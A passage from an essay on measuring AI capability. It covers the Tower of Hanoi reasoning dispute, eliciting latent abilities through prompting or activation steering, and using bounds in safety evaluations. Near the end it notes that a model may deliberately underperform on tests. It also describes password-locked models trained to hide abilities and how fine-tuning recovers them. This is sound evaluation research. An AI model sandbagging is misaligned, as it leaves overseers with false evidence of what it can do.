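But a system can sometimes answer through its internal activity. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues reported on a patient whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. The researchers asked him questions and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. Brain scans showed the right answer to five of six questions. This was performance, because he produced the brain activity in response to the questions.

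### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, used this puzzle and others about swapping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river to compare models that reason at length with similar models that do not. Each puzzle was made larger in small steps. The models without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

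*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the experiment could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model might be able to solve the puzzle but run out of space to write the moves. The reply also pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people have no solution when the boat holds three, so even a perfect solver would have failed them.

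Later results partly support each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited the river puzzles to ones that had solutions, and models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. But models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give their solution in stages. Eight discs need only 255 moves, so lack of space for the answer cannot be the whole explanation.

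Small errors may explain much of the rest. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle with 10 discs, which takes 1,023 moves, is about 36 percent (0.999^1,023). With 15 discs, its chance is practically zero. A total collapse can therefore occur without any sudden loss of ability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues corrected such errors by asking for one move at a time and taking votes among repeated answers. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompts included a strategy for choosing moves, so the result shows that a model can follow a given method for a million moves with the right support, but not that it can find the method or keep going without that support.

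### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Elicitation can greatly improve a model's performance without further training. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and extended reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors on puzzles about people in a line, except the longest ones.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or a change to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. They tested a method of bringing out latent capabilities that has three steps:

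1. Run two versions of one model on the same questions, such as one that reasons step by step and one that doesn't, and record the difference in their internal activity.
2. Convert this difference into a form that fits a second model.
3. Add it to the second model's activity while that model answers questions.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this raised the score of Qwen1.5-7B from 8.0 to 20.1 percent. The version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 18.2 percent, even with a prompt to reason step by step. In another experiment, a pattern taken from a model with 4 billion parameters raised the score of a model with 14 billion from 61.1 to 71.3 percent on a different mathematics test. The larger model's own further training had raised its score only to 67.8 percent.

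A tester can judge whether a change brought out an ability or taught it by asking how much of the ability the change contains. The instruction "think step by step" contains no algebra, so if it doubles a model's algebra score, the algebra must have come from the model. A prompt that sets out the steps of long division, by contrast, supplies the method. The patterns of activity are harder to judge because they consist of thousands of numbers taken from another model. But the same pattern is applied to every question, so it cannot contain the individual answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found larger gains where the capability was already more strongly represented in the model, whereas teaching would be expected to help most where the capability was missing.

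An improvement that goes well beyond what the change could have taught also suggests that the ability was already there. Someone who translates a whole novel after seeing three sentences of French already knew French, because three sentences don't contain enough of the language to teach it. A tester can make the same change to a model that certainly lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the change probably taught the ability.

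One of Firestone's examples may show programs being taught an ability rather than revealing one they already had. Many image-labelling programs label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" because they rely on texture. When researchers trained such programs on images in which texture didn't help, the programs learned to use shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape before, but the task didn't require it. By the definition of Balasubramanian and colleagues, however, the programs lacked the ability until this training. They had the potential to use shape, but the experiment does not show that they already had the capability.

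### Lower and upper bounds

A successful demonstration shows that a system can do at least this much under the test conditions, provided that it did not use a shortcut. This lower bound is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to rely on the system. For example, a clinic that wants a program to read X-rays can ignore what the program might do with a better prompt if nobody at the clinic will use that prompt.

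Someone who wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into a bank's computers needs an upper bound on its ability, which a failed test does not provide. Suppose a tester tries five prompts and the model succeeds 0, 0, 2, 0 and 31 percent of the time. If she had stopped after four, she would have reported a best result of 2 percent. Running the first prompt a thousand more times would have measured its success rate more precisely, but would not have revealed the higher rate with the fifth. A model may also fail a test because it underperforms deliberately.

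This is the best argument for defining intelligence by potential. Like the sleeping mathematician, the model had its ability before anyone saw it, and people who must prepare for what a system might do need a word for ability that hasn't been shown. The "Levels of AGI" framework only partly meets this need because it still requires a demonstration.

Redefining intelligence does not measure a system's potential. If potential includes everything more training could add, almost any model has a great deal of it, and the word no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. A claim that a model cannot do something, or could do it with a little help, needs its own evidence.

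A mathematical proof can sometimes set an upper bound on what a model can do. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the kind of network behind most language models cannot solve many problems that need a long sequence of steps if it has to answer at once. This limit does not apply in the same way when the model can write out intermediate steps, so the proof sets an upper bound only for a model that must answer at once.

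More often, the evidence that a model lacks an ability is a thorough search that fails to find it. This evidence is stronger if the testers have more time, skill and computing power than the people they are worried about, and if they also try training the model on the task. They can check their methods on an ability they have hidden themselves. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 by training models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the ability back without the password. If a method repeatedly recovers hidden abilities of this kind, its failure to find another is stronger evidence that none exists, though it might still miss an ability hidden in a different way.

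An upper bound based on a search also depends on the tools available at the time. The two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score required no change to the model, so its earlier score was not its limit.
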